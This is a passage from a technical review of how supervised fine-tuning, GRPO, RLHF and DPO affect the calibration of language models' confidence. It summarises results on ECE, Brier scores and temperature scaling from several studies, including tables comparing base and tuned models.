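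Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same point for whole responses in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The expected reward is a linear function of the responses' probabilities, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on a single correct response, although any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. When the team trained Qwen3-8B, its average confidence on a set of competition maths problems rose from about 88% to over 98%. Overconfidence, measured only over the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 31.2 to 36.2 points.

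They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that samples several answers to each question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 24 of 32 answers are right, the right ones score 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The scores are zero only when all 32 answers earn the same reward, so training keeps pushing the model to change its answers to a question as long as some are right and some are wrong.

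Cross-entropy favours 70% only while the model cannot tell the questions apart. If it is trained on the same few hundred questions many times, it can memorise the answers and become overconfident, as networks trained from scratch did. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore safest with many different examples and few passes over them.

Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate probabilities, for instance by subtracting the model's probability for an answer from that answer's reward. In the example, if p is the model's probability for A, the average reward is 0.7 − p for A and p − 0.7 for B. At p = 90%, these are −0.2 and 0.2, so training moves probability back to B. At p = 70%, both are zero and the probabilities stay where they are. Training with this reward lowers the average Brier score, which is smallest at p = 70%.

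The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best average score. If the right label is known, though, there is little reason to sample answers. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that training directly on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

Some models write their confidence as a number. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on that number, so the same answer earns the same reward whether the model writes 99 or 50. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that when the reward includes a score for the stated confidence, the best number to state is the true chance of being right if and only if the score is a proper scoring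 rule.

### The two methods on the same decisions

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They trained one set of models on 500 everyday-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA and also tested them on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They trained the other set to label messages safe or unsafe, using 500 examples of OpenAI's moderation data, and also tested them on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

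The table gives accuracy and then ECE for the 8-billion-weight model. The last column is a repair that the paper proposes.

| Test data | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (in-domain) | 80.51 / 16.78 | 81.33 / 5.96 | 83.78 / 14.80 | 82.36 / 10.55 |
| OpenBookQA (out-of-domain) | 91.60 / 7.22 | 91.80 / 4.29 | 94.39 / 4.88 | 95.59 / 1.83 |
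| OpenAI Moderation (in-domain) | 81.78 / 17.33 | 88.08 / 3.91 | 88.81 / 10.68 | 88.47 / 7.11 |
| XSTest (out-of-domain) | 83.56 / 15.45 | 86.78 / 6.84 | 86.22 / 13.54 | 88.67 / 6.41 |

Across three model sizes and four test sets, GRPO was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases, by 2.8 points on average. Its ECE averaged 13.3 points, compared with 6.3 for supervised fine-tuning and 18.2 before fine-tuning.

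GRPO lowered ECE relative to the untrained model mostly by raising accuracy. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Averaged over the 12 cases, this sum was 98.3% before training and 99.3% after GRPO, so the models remained nearly certain of their answers. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, lowered their confidence to about 89%.

Yaldiz and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, so their models were overconfident before either kind of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that instruction tuning usually degrades the calibration of a pretrained model's next-token probabilities. The results of Yaldiz and colleagues therefore show that GRPO failed to correct overconfidence, but not that it caused it. They argue that GRPO would make a well-calibrated model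 overconfident too, for much the same reason as in the 70% example, but they did not test this.

The GRPO and supervised models also differed in more than their training objective. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the supervised models answered at once, so some of the difference in confidence may come from the reasoning and not from the reward. GRPO ran for 20 epochs and supervised fine-tuning for 5, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint of each on the test data.

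### Confidence after written reasoning

Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the reasoning matters a great deal. Yaldiz and colleagues first sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models and measured the probability of the final answer token. It was above 99% in between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of these showed uncertainty about the answer.

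They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model's answer switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence was still close to 100%. They conclude that the answer token merely copies the conclusion of the text before it.

Any uncertainty would then show up only as differences in reasoning between responses. Suppose 7 out of 10 responses to a question argue for A and 3 argue for B, and each ends by giving its answer a probability of 99%. Anyone who reads a single response sees 99% confidence, although the model chooses A only 70% of the time. Sampling several responses and counting the answers would reveal the disagreement, but it would take several times as much compute.

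Confidence values that a model writes out have a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models nearly always state one of a few high values, and that this persists throughout reinforcement learning even when the reward includes calibration. They prove that values the model rarely samples get only weak updates. They therefore add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wide range of values. This reduced calibration errors across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

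### Repairs to reinforcement learning

Yaldiz and colleagues' fix applies GRPO to the reasoning as before but trains the answer token with a cross-entropy loss. The target is 100% on the model's chosen label if it is right, and equal probability on all the options if it is wrong. They chose equal probabilities because pushing a wrong answer's probability any lower could make the model write a label that contradicts its own reasoning.

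The repair lowered GRPO's ECE in all 12 cases, to 8.5 points on average, without reducing average accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE in 9 of those cases.

The targets themselves leave some overconfidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, the average target for its chosen label is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%, which is 15 points too high. In general, with accuracy a and K options, average confidence exceeds accuracy by

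$$\left(a + \frac{1-a}{K}\right) - a = \frac{1-a}{K}$$

On the moderation data, with two labels and an accuracy of about 89%, that is between 5 and 6 points. The repaired models had an ECE between 7.1 and 8.7 on this data, so the design of the targets may cause much of the remaining error. A proper scoring rule would not have this bias.

Correcting the probabilities after training can also reduce ECE. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out labels to adjust confidence values without reversing their order, cut the ECE of the 8-billion-weight GRPO model on moderation from 10.68 to 4.07. But if nearly every answer has a confidence close to 100%, such a correction mostly replaces 100% with the model's overall accuracy. This lowers ECE but still gives users little help in deciding which answers to check.

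Ma and colleagues separate the two goals in another way. Their model writes its reasoning and then a confidence value, and each part gets its own reward. The target for the confidence value combines whether that response was right with the share of sampled responses to the same question that were right, which is less noisy than a single 0 or 1. On five sets of maths problems, this training reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 43.5 points to 12.8, partly because accuracy rose by 11.8%. Accuracy matched that of plain GRPO.

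### Predicting likes and dislikes

The best calibration result for supervised fine-tuning comes from a very noisy task. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used reactions to reader comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The model was given 3 to 72 of a user's earlier reactions and had to predict whether the user liked or disliked the next comment. It saw neither the news article nor anything else about the user. Three quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish, which has few speakers and varied spelling. Many comments mixed languages.

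The study fine-tuned two sizes of Ministral 3, an open model family, for one epoch on 57,185 reactions. The 13,759 test reactions came from other users. The baseline was the share of likes among each user's earlier reactions.

| Predictor | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's share of past likes | 59.0 | 6.4 | 0.248 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
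| 3 billion weights, before | 49.1 | 16.5 | 0.281 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| 3 billion weights, fine-tuned | 70.9 | 0.9 | 0.188 | 73.0 | 64.3 |
| 8 billion weights, before | 53.6 | 20.0 | 0.294 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 0.6 | 0.162 | 78.3 | 66.2 |

Before fine-tuning, both models were less accurate and less well calibrated than the baseline, and the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but more overconfident. Fine-tuning reduced the larger model's ECE from 20.0 points to 0.6. On a test set of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.6 points by chance if its predictions were spread evenly over the bins.

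The gain came from more than a uniform drop in confidence. The model was 12 points more confident when right than when wrong after fine-tuning, compared with 3 points before. The chance that it rated a randomly chosen liked comment as more likely to be liked than a randomly chosen disliked one rose from 59% to 83%.

Conditions were close to ideal for cross-entropy. The model saw tens of thousands of different examples once each, and people with similar histories react differently to similar comments, so the training data contained many cases like the 70% example. In Yaldiz and colleagues' study, which used 500 examples, five epochs and different tasks, supervised fine-tuning left an in-domain ECE of 3.5 to 8.8 points. Xie, Tang and colleagues kept training Llama3-8B after its accuracy had levelled off, and its ECE reached 17 points on school science questions.

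Schwager and colleagues tested one model family on one website and had no out-of-domain data. Calibration would probably be worse on less familiar material. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) fine-tuned several models on 12,800 decisions from 20 sources, using cross-entropy plus the Brier score, and tested them on 59 sources, many of which the models had never seen. Qwen3.5-4B was right on 88.5% of new items from the training sources but only 70.1% of items from the least familiar ones. Its ECE over all answerable items was 11.3 points. SmolLM2-1.7B, trained the same way, had a lower ECE of 6.9 points, although it was 15 points less accurate overall.

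### Confidence in generated answers

Fine-tuning has less predictable effects when the model writes a sentence or a calculation instead of a label. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models, from BART-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage, and school maths. It computed 12 confidence scores for each model and task, for 216 combinations in total. Some scores use the probabilities of the generated tokens, and others measure how much several generated answers agree.

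The paper calls its measure calibration, but it is a measure of ranking. It discards answers in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. The result is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

AUC is the area under the curve of remaining quality. A PRR of 1 means that the confidence scores rank the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means that they rank them no better than chance.

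After supervised fine-tuning, PRR was lower in 112 combinations of model, task and score and higher in 104. This near-even split is less informative than it seems, because some of the 12 scores rise with confidence and others, such as entropy, rise with doubt. For BART on the question-answering task, PRR rose by 0.626 with average token probability and fell by 0.638 with average token entropy. The paper's appendix attributes such mirrored results to the scores' opposite signs, but the totals include one as an improvement and the other as a decline. With average token probability alone, PRR rose in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were on maths.

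The instability of PRR during training is better evidence of a problem. PRR could drop by up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and by up to 0.20 when average token probability was the confidence score. The score that ranked answers best after one epoch was not always the best after ten, so a developer who picks one early in training may end up with a poor one.

The study also found that between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident but less accurate on 51% of the test questions about passages, and less confident but more accurate on 12%. In one example, a model at first answered correctly, with a confidence of 0.39, that lightning can strike twice in the same place. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

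Cross-entropy still trains probabilities here, but for particular words. If a model gives 45% to "Yes, it can" and 45% to "Yes, lightning can strike twice", it puts 90% on the right answer but only 45% on either sentence. Training on one of the two wordings raises that sentence's probability without making the model more likely to be right. When each label is a single letter, different wordings cannot split the probability. On two of the three tasks, the study also found that confidence rose slightly with an answer's similarity to the training data.

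### Stated confidence on an unrelated test

After Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors, the Brier score of its stated confidence on TruthfulQA worsened, rising by 14.7 points. The training data consisted of biographical questions and answers, so the loss never scored the model's stated confidence, and any change in it was a side effect.

The side effect was small for a method that ignores the tokens hardest for the model to predict, which raised the Brier score by only 1.9 points. But the model learned little, with accuracy on the new facts at 53.8%, against 53.5% without training. A related method that gives less weight to hard tokens raised the Brier score by 12.7 points, even though accuracy on the new facts reached only 62.5%.

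An unfamiliar test alone does not explain the difference from the better results, because supervised fine-tuning also lowered ECE on OpenBookQA and XSTest, which Yaldiz and colleagues had left out of training. But those tests had the same form as the training tasks, and confidence was measured as the probability of a label. TruthfulQA covered a different subject from the author questions, and the model had to write its confidence as a number. Reading the probabilities of the answer options on TruthfulQA, or asking the model to state its confidence in its answers to the author questions, could separate these two causes. Prashant and colleagues report neither test.

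## Calibrated base language models and the earlier classifier results

In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their large base language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also found that its model lost much of this calibration when trained to be an assistant. These findings overlap with those of the earlier studies of BERT and RoBERTa, but the earlier studies measured classifiers after supervised fine-tuning, whereas the later reports found good calibration in base models before any tuning. Later papers often cite the two groups together as if they had found the same thing.

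### Multiple-choice questions with lettered options

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion weights. Each prompt labeled the answer options with letters, and the researchers took the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large shared collection of tests; MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects; and three other sets, including TruthfulQA.

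The largest model was well calibrated on all of them. Larger models were almost always better calibrated than smaller ones, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably related, which counts against the idea that a model is calibrated only where it is accurate. Still, the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, as in the classifier studies.

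Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Twenty solved examples did not fix this. The model did better when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false, though it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

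The best-known version of the claim is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the base model as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU. Calibration on the same questions was significantly worse after OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The report shows the change in a pair of charts and gives no ECE. A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams.

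Both companies' charts include the probability of every option, which can make calibration look better than it does when only the top answers are counted. Suppose a model gives its top answer 97% and the other three options 1% each, and the top answer is right 70% of the time. Its top answers are overconfident by 27 points. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time on average, a gap of 9 points. Top answers make up a quarter of all options, so the ECE over all options is 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 9 = 13.5 points, half the figure for top answers alone. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in their ECE figures by using only the top answers, as most classifier studies do.

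### Poor calibration in T5, BART and GPT-2

Two years earlier, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether language models' probabilities were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They tested T5 with 3 and 11 billion weights, BART with 400 million and GPT-2 with 700 million, along with versions fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets.

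The prompt showed the options, but the model had to produce the text of the answer. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each option and rescaled the results to sum to 100%. The table gives accuracy and then ECE over all the options.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion weights, several multiple-choice sets | 31.3 / 23.1 | 76.9 / 9.5 |
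| T5, 11 billion weights, same sets | 35.9 / 20.6 | 81.6 / 6.7 |
| BART, same sets | 29.5 / 22.5 | 66.2 / 16.6 |
| GPT-2, same sets | 27.2 / 24.4 | 41.4 / 24.3 |
| T5, 3 billion weights, MMLU | 26.8 / 24.8 | 43.7 / 22.2 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, MMLU | 27.4 / 23.5 | 47.9 / 17.5 |

On MMLU, the smaller T5 was barely better than random guessing before fine-tuning. If its top-label calibration error was about twice its ECE over all options, as in the four-option example, its average confidence was about 76%. A model that cannot answer the questions could still be calibrated by giving each option a probability of 25%, but T5 did not do this.

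These results are compatible with the later claim because the models and the method both differed. T5 and BART learned to restore damaged text, while GPT-2 and Anthropic's models learned to predict the next token. GPT-2 was slightly smaller than the smallest of Anthropic's models. Using the full text of an answer also splits probability between different wordings. In one example, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated", which means nearly the same, got 0.94. Summing the probabilities of several paraphrases improved calibration on the multiple-choice sets.

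Supervised fine-tuning improved the calibration of T5 and BART but hardly changed GPT-2's, although GPT-2 became more accurate. The claim that tuning damages calibration therefore applies to models that are already well calibrated. When a model starts out poorly calibrated, training on the right answers can improve its calibration, as it did for the overconfident Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned.

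Jiang and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted on some datasets did not suit others. They fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of datasets, but the best value for the test sets was 1.13, so the correction made the model underconfident. Desai and Durrett's classifiers had the opposite problem, needing higher temperatures on new sources than on familiar ones.

### What the classifier studies anticipated

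Desai and Durrett found in 2020 that pretrained networks could give usable probabilities without correction. Kadavath and colleagues cite them, along with Jiang and colleagues, as examples of work in which predictions typically needed adjusting. That describes Jiang's results better than Desai and Durrett's, since BERT and RoBERTa had in-domain calibration errors below 3 points without any adjustment. Kadavath and colleagues say that a promising result on MMLU for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, led them to try different multiple-choice formats, so the classifier studies had little influence on their finding. OpenAI's passage on calibration cites no earlier work.

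*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites Desai and Durrett, along with Kadavath and colleagues, as evidence that pretrained language models can be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites Desai and Durrett, along with OpenAI, for the claim that base models have calibrated next-token probabilities. Desai and Durrett tested only fine-tuned classifiers, so their result does not directly support that claim. He, Chen and Zhu provide closer evidence, because they measured RoBERTa's calibration on hidden words before fine-tuning.

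Zhu and colleagues measured next-token calibration in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. All eight had an ECE below 10 points on general text. They also tested copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining. ECE on general text fell to a low level early and stayed there while accuracy kept rising, so the model's next-token predictions were calibrated before it reached its final accuracy.

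The results for base language models and fine-tuned classifiers agree only partly on the effect of model size. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were clearly better calibrated when completing the names of people, places and other things in Wikipedia text, but only slightly better on general text. All the Pythia models scored close to chance on MMLU, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models spread their probabilities more evenly. Among fine-tuned classifiers, size also helped most on hard or unfamiliar data, but it often made in-domain calibration slightly worse.

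Researchers seem to have reached this result without drawing on the classifier studies of model size. Jiang and colleagues found that the larger T5 was better calibrated and contrasted this with Guo and colleagues' 2017 results for image networks. They explained that language models train on so much text that extra weights improve the fit without overfitting. Kadavath and colleagues credit the BIG Bench project with showing earlier that calibration improves with size. Zhu and colleagues cite neither Dan and Roth nor Xiao, Liang and colleagues, who had compared pretrained text networks of different sizes.

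Research on language models draws most clearly on the classifier literature when it studies how later tuning harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on instructions paired with responses, comparing Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, with an equal number of conversations written by volunteers. Calibration generally worsened with each pass through the data, and Alpaca did more harm. They suspect that Alpaca's responses are too similar to one another. A plot of the responses' representations fits this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

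They also tried LoRA, because He, Chen and Zhu had argued that such methods reduce forgetting. LoRA limited the damage to calibration, and further epochs changed ECE by only about a tenth of a point. This agrees with most of the results for RoBERTa, although LoRA did not prevent overconfidence in later experiments with Llama3-8B. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, compared their own models before and after RLHF and found that the tuning damaged calibration.

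### What did not carry over

A model can be well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning even if it was poorly calibrated before. GPT-2's probabilities were poor from the start, and T5's became much better after fine-tuning. Good calibration before fine-tuning can also be lost, as when Xie, Tang and colleagues kept training Llama3-8B until its ECE reached 17 points. Good calibration in a base model is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of a classifier later built from it.

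The output layers also differ. BERT's label layer starts from random weights, while a base language model uses an output layer already trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of words. The probability of the letter B in an answer therefore comes from the same training as any other next-token probability. However, the model must also infer from the prompt what B stands for, which may be why solved examples help.

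Kadavath and colleagues ran one experiment that closely resembles the classifier studies. They added a new output layer to the 52-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target, with cross-entropy as the loss.

After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the network was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. It was mostly underconfident on those tasks, whereas BERT and RoBERTa had tended to be overconfident on new data. The table compares this version with one trained on all the listed tasks except school maths. AUROC is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher probability than one it usually cannot.

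| Test questions | AUROC (%), trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC (%), four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4 | 0.151 | 87.3 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 0.194 | 98.7 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 60.6 | 0.431 | 85.3 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 | 0.164 | 88.1 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 62.4 | 0.200 | 75.2 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version already ranked the arithmetic questions well, and much of its Brier score there came from probabilities at the wrong level. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Training on more tasks also helped on school maths, which neither version had seen, but there it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The base model's good calibration on multiple-choice questions did not prevent the new layer's errors on unfamiliar data.

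Confidence is also harder to define for free answers than for fixed labels, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Without solved examples, these estimates were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples, they were reasonably well calibrated.

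Finally, the two literatures used different baselines. BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated than classifiers with little or no pretraining, while GPT-4's base model was better calibrated than the assistant OpenAI made from it. The GPT-4 comparison shows that later training reduced calibration, but not how much pretraining had contributed to it. An untrained GPT-4 would not be a useful baseline, since a language model without pretraining cannot answer questions.

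### A condition for calibrated free answers

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why a base model might be calibrated on whole answers even though its training loss scores only individual tokens. They sample 50 answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and its accuracy is how often that group is right.

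Their argument starts from the loss. Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% on its favourite meaning but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The loss on an answer splits into two parts:

$$-\ln P(\text{answer}) = -\ln P(\text{meaning}) - \ln P(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The model could scale the probabilities of all the wordings of its favourite meaning down to a total of 60% and scale the rest up to 40%. That would leave the second part unchanged. If we count only whether the favourite is right, the average of the first part falls from

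$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696 \quad \text{to} \quad -0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

A miscalibrated model can therefore always reduce its loss by an adjustment of this kind. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining already makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible for a model trained on a vast amount of varied text, but they have only partial theoretical support for it.

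A model can easily learn an adjustment only if it can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. For example, it has to change the probability of "The" in "The capital of France is Paris" according to an answer that comes five words later. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration where the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

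They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The questions covered trivia, facts and maths. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made no significant difference, unlike in the multiple-choice experiments of Kadavath, Zhu and their colleagues. One possible reason is that small models struggle with the format of lettered questions, which sampled answers avoid, but no experiment has separated the effects of size and format.

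Base models became underconfident on maths when they wrote out their reasoning first. The theory allows this miscalibration, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. If 30 of 50 sampled responses reach the same answer and the rest give various other answers, confidence is 60%, yet the most common answer may be right almost every time. Yaldiz and colleagues found overconfidence instead because they used the answer token's probability in single responses, which does not capture disagreement between responses.

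As a further check, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA modules to predict a model's own distribution of answers to school maths problems. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The check does not require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it on unlabelled questions.

The theory also suggests why neural classifiers vary so much in calibration. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train classifiers often watch the error rate instead and keep training while the loss gets worse, as happened with the 110-layer image network in 2017. A classifier that stops training when its held-out loss is lowest should be better calibrated, whether or not it is pretrained. This fits the short fine-tuning schedules of BERT and RoBERTa, and it suggests that training time matters more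 to the earlier results than the original papers allowed for.

### Supervised tuning and tuning on preferences

The theory covers any training with cross-entropy, including supervised fine-tuning, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. DPO also gave the worst calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

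Zhu and colleagues' results do not fit this division neatly, because their supervised tuning damaged calibration and three epochs of RLHF afterwards did no further harm. Supervised tuning preserves calibration only if it stops near the lowest loss on text like the test questions, and three passes through a small set of instructions may not stop there. After one epoch, the model tuned on the volunteers' conversations was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA, but its calibration then worsened. Zhu and colleagues' experiment may provide little evidence about how RLHF affects a well-calibrated base model, because calibration was already damaged when RLHF began and they used LoRA throughout that stage.

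The tuning that developers apply in practice, supervised or not, usually leaves a model less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It also separates the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

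| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.8 / 6.6 | 68.8 / 11.8 | 69.1 / 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 / 5.7 | 78.6 / 8.0 | 79.3 / 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 / 4.3 | 69.8 / 24.0 | 73.0 / 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 / 4.0 | 82.1 / 11.3 | 83.2 / 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 / 6.2 | 57.0 / 38.4 | 58.1 / 42.1 |
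| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 / 10.3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 74.5 / 24.5 |
| Average | 68.1 / 6.2 | 71.8 / 19.3 | 72.9 / 22.0 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, so the objection that calibration simply follows accuracy does not hold here. If the tuned models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence with the template was about 95%. The base models' average confidence was at most 74%, because average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE.

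The paper describes the ECE and the Brier score as averages over all four options, but the figures must be for the top answer only. The smaller Gemma model, tuned and with the chat template, has a Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy, which is too high for an average over all four options. The calibration errors can therefore be compared with those in the classifier studies. The base models' errors of 4 to 10 points are higher than the roughly 2 points RoBERTa reached in-domain and close to its range on new sources. A base model can be much better calibrated than its chat version and still be worse calibrated than a classifier fine-tuned for the task.

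The base models still do better than the tuned models when they have to state their confidence as a percentage, but both kinds do much worse. The average error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models with the chat template. Calibrated token probabilities are therefore not enough to make a model's stated confidence calibrated.

The researchers then showed the tuned models a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models gave the same answer a probability 16 points higher when it appeared as their own. The difference was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 for verbal levels such as "somewhat high". Presenting the answer as the user's is thus an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though it doesn't correct the tuned models' other errors.

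### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

If a base model is better calibrated than the assistant made from it, the base model's probabilities can serve as a reference for calibrating the assistant. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of unlabelled questions.

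Using every question for this makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the two models choose different answers to 20 of 100 questions. On those 20, the base model gives its own choices an average confidence of 25% and is right 25% of the time, while the tuned model is right 50% of the time. If the tuned model copied the base model's confidence, its confidence on those questions would average 25 points too low, which alone would add 5 points to its ECE over the 100 questions.

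Temperature scaling makes the problem worse. With two options, disagreement means that the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than 50%, but no temperature can lower a model's confidence in its top answer below 50%, so the fit keeps raising the temperature. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, provided the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share. This claim is too general, because with four options a finite temperature can still fit best if the base model prefers the tuned model's close second choice. Their remedy, which is to use only the questions on which both models choose the same answer, does not depend on this claim.

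On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points, compared with 9.8 for ordinary temperature scaling with labelled questions. The reference can also be the base version of a different model. Using base Gemma 3 to correct GPT-4o on medical exam questions cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

The remaining error of 7 to 9 points is comparable to that of many base models, and a single temperature cannot correct a tuned model that ranks its answers badly. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

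Two later methods, *BaseCal* (2026) and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), also use the pretrained model to calibrate its tuned version. Both cite Chen and colleagues' critical study of pretrained classifiers. The approach would not have worked directly for BERT, because BERT had no label probabilities to copy before fine-tuning.
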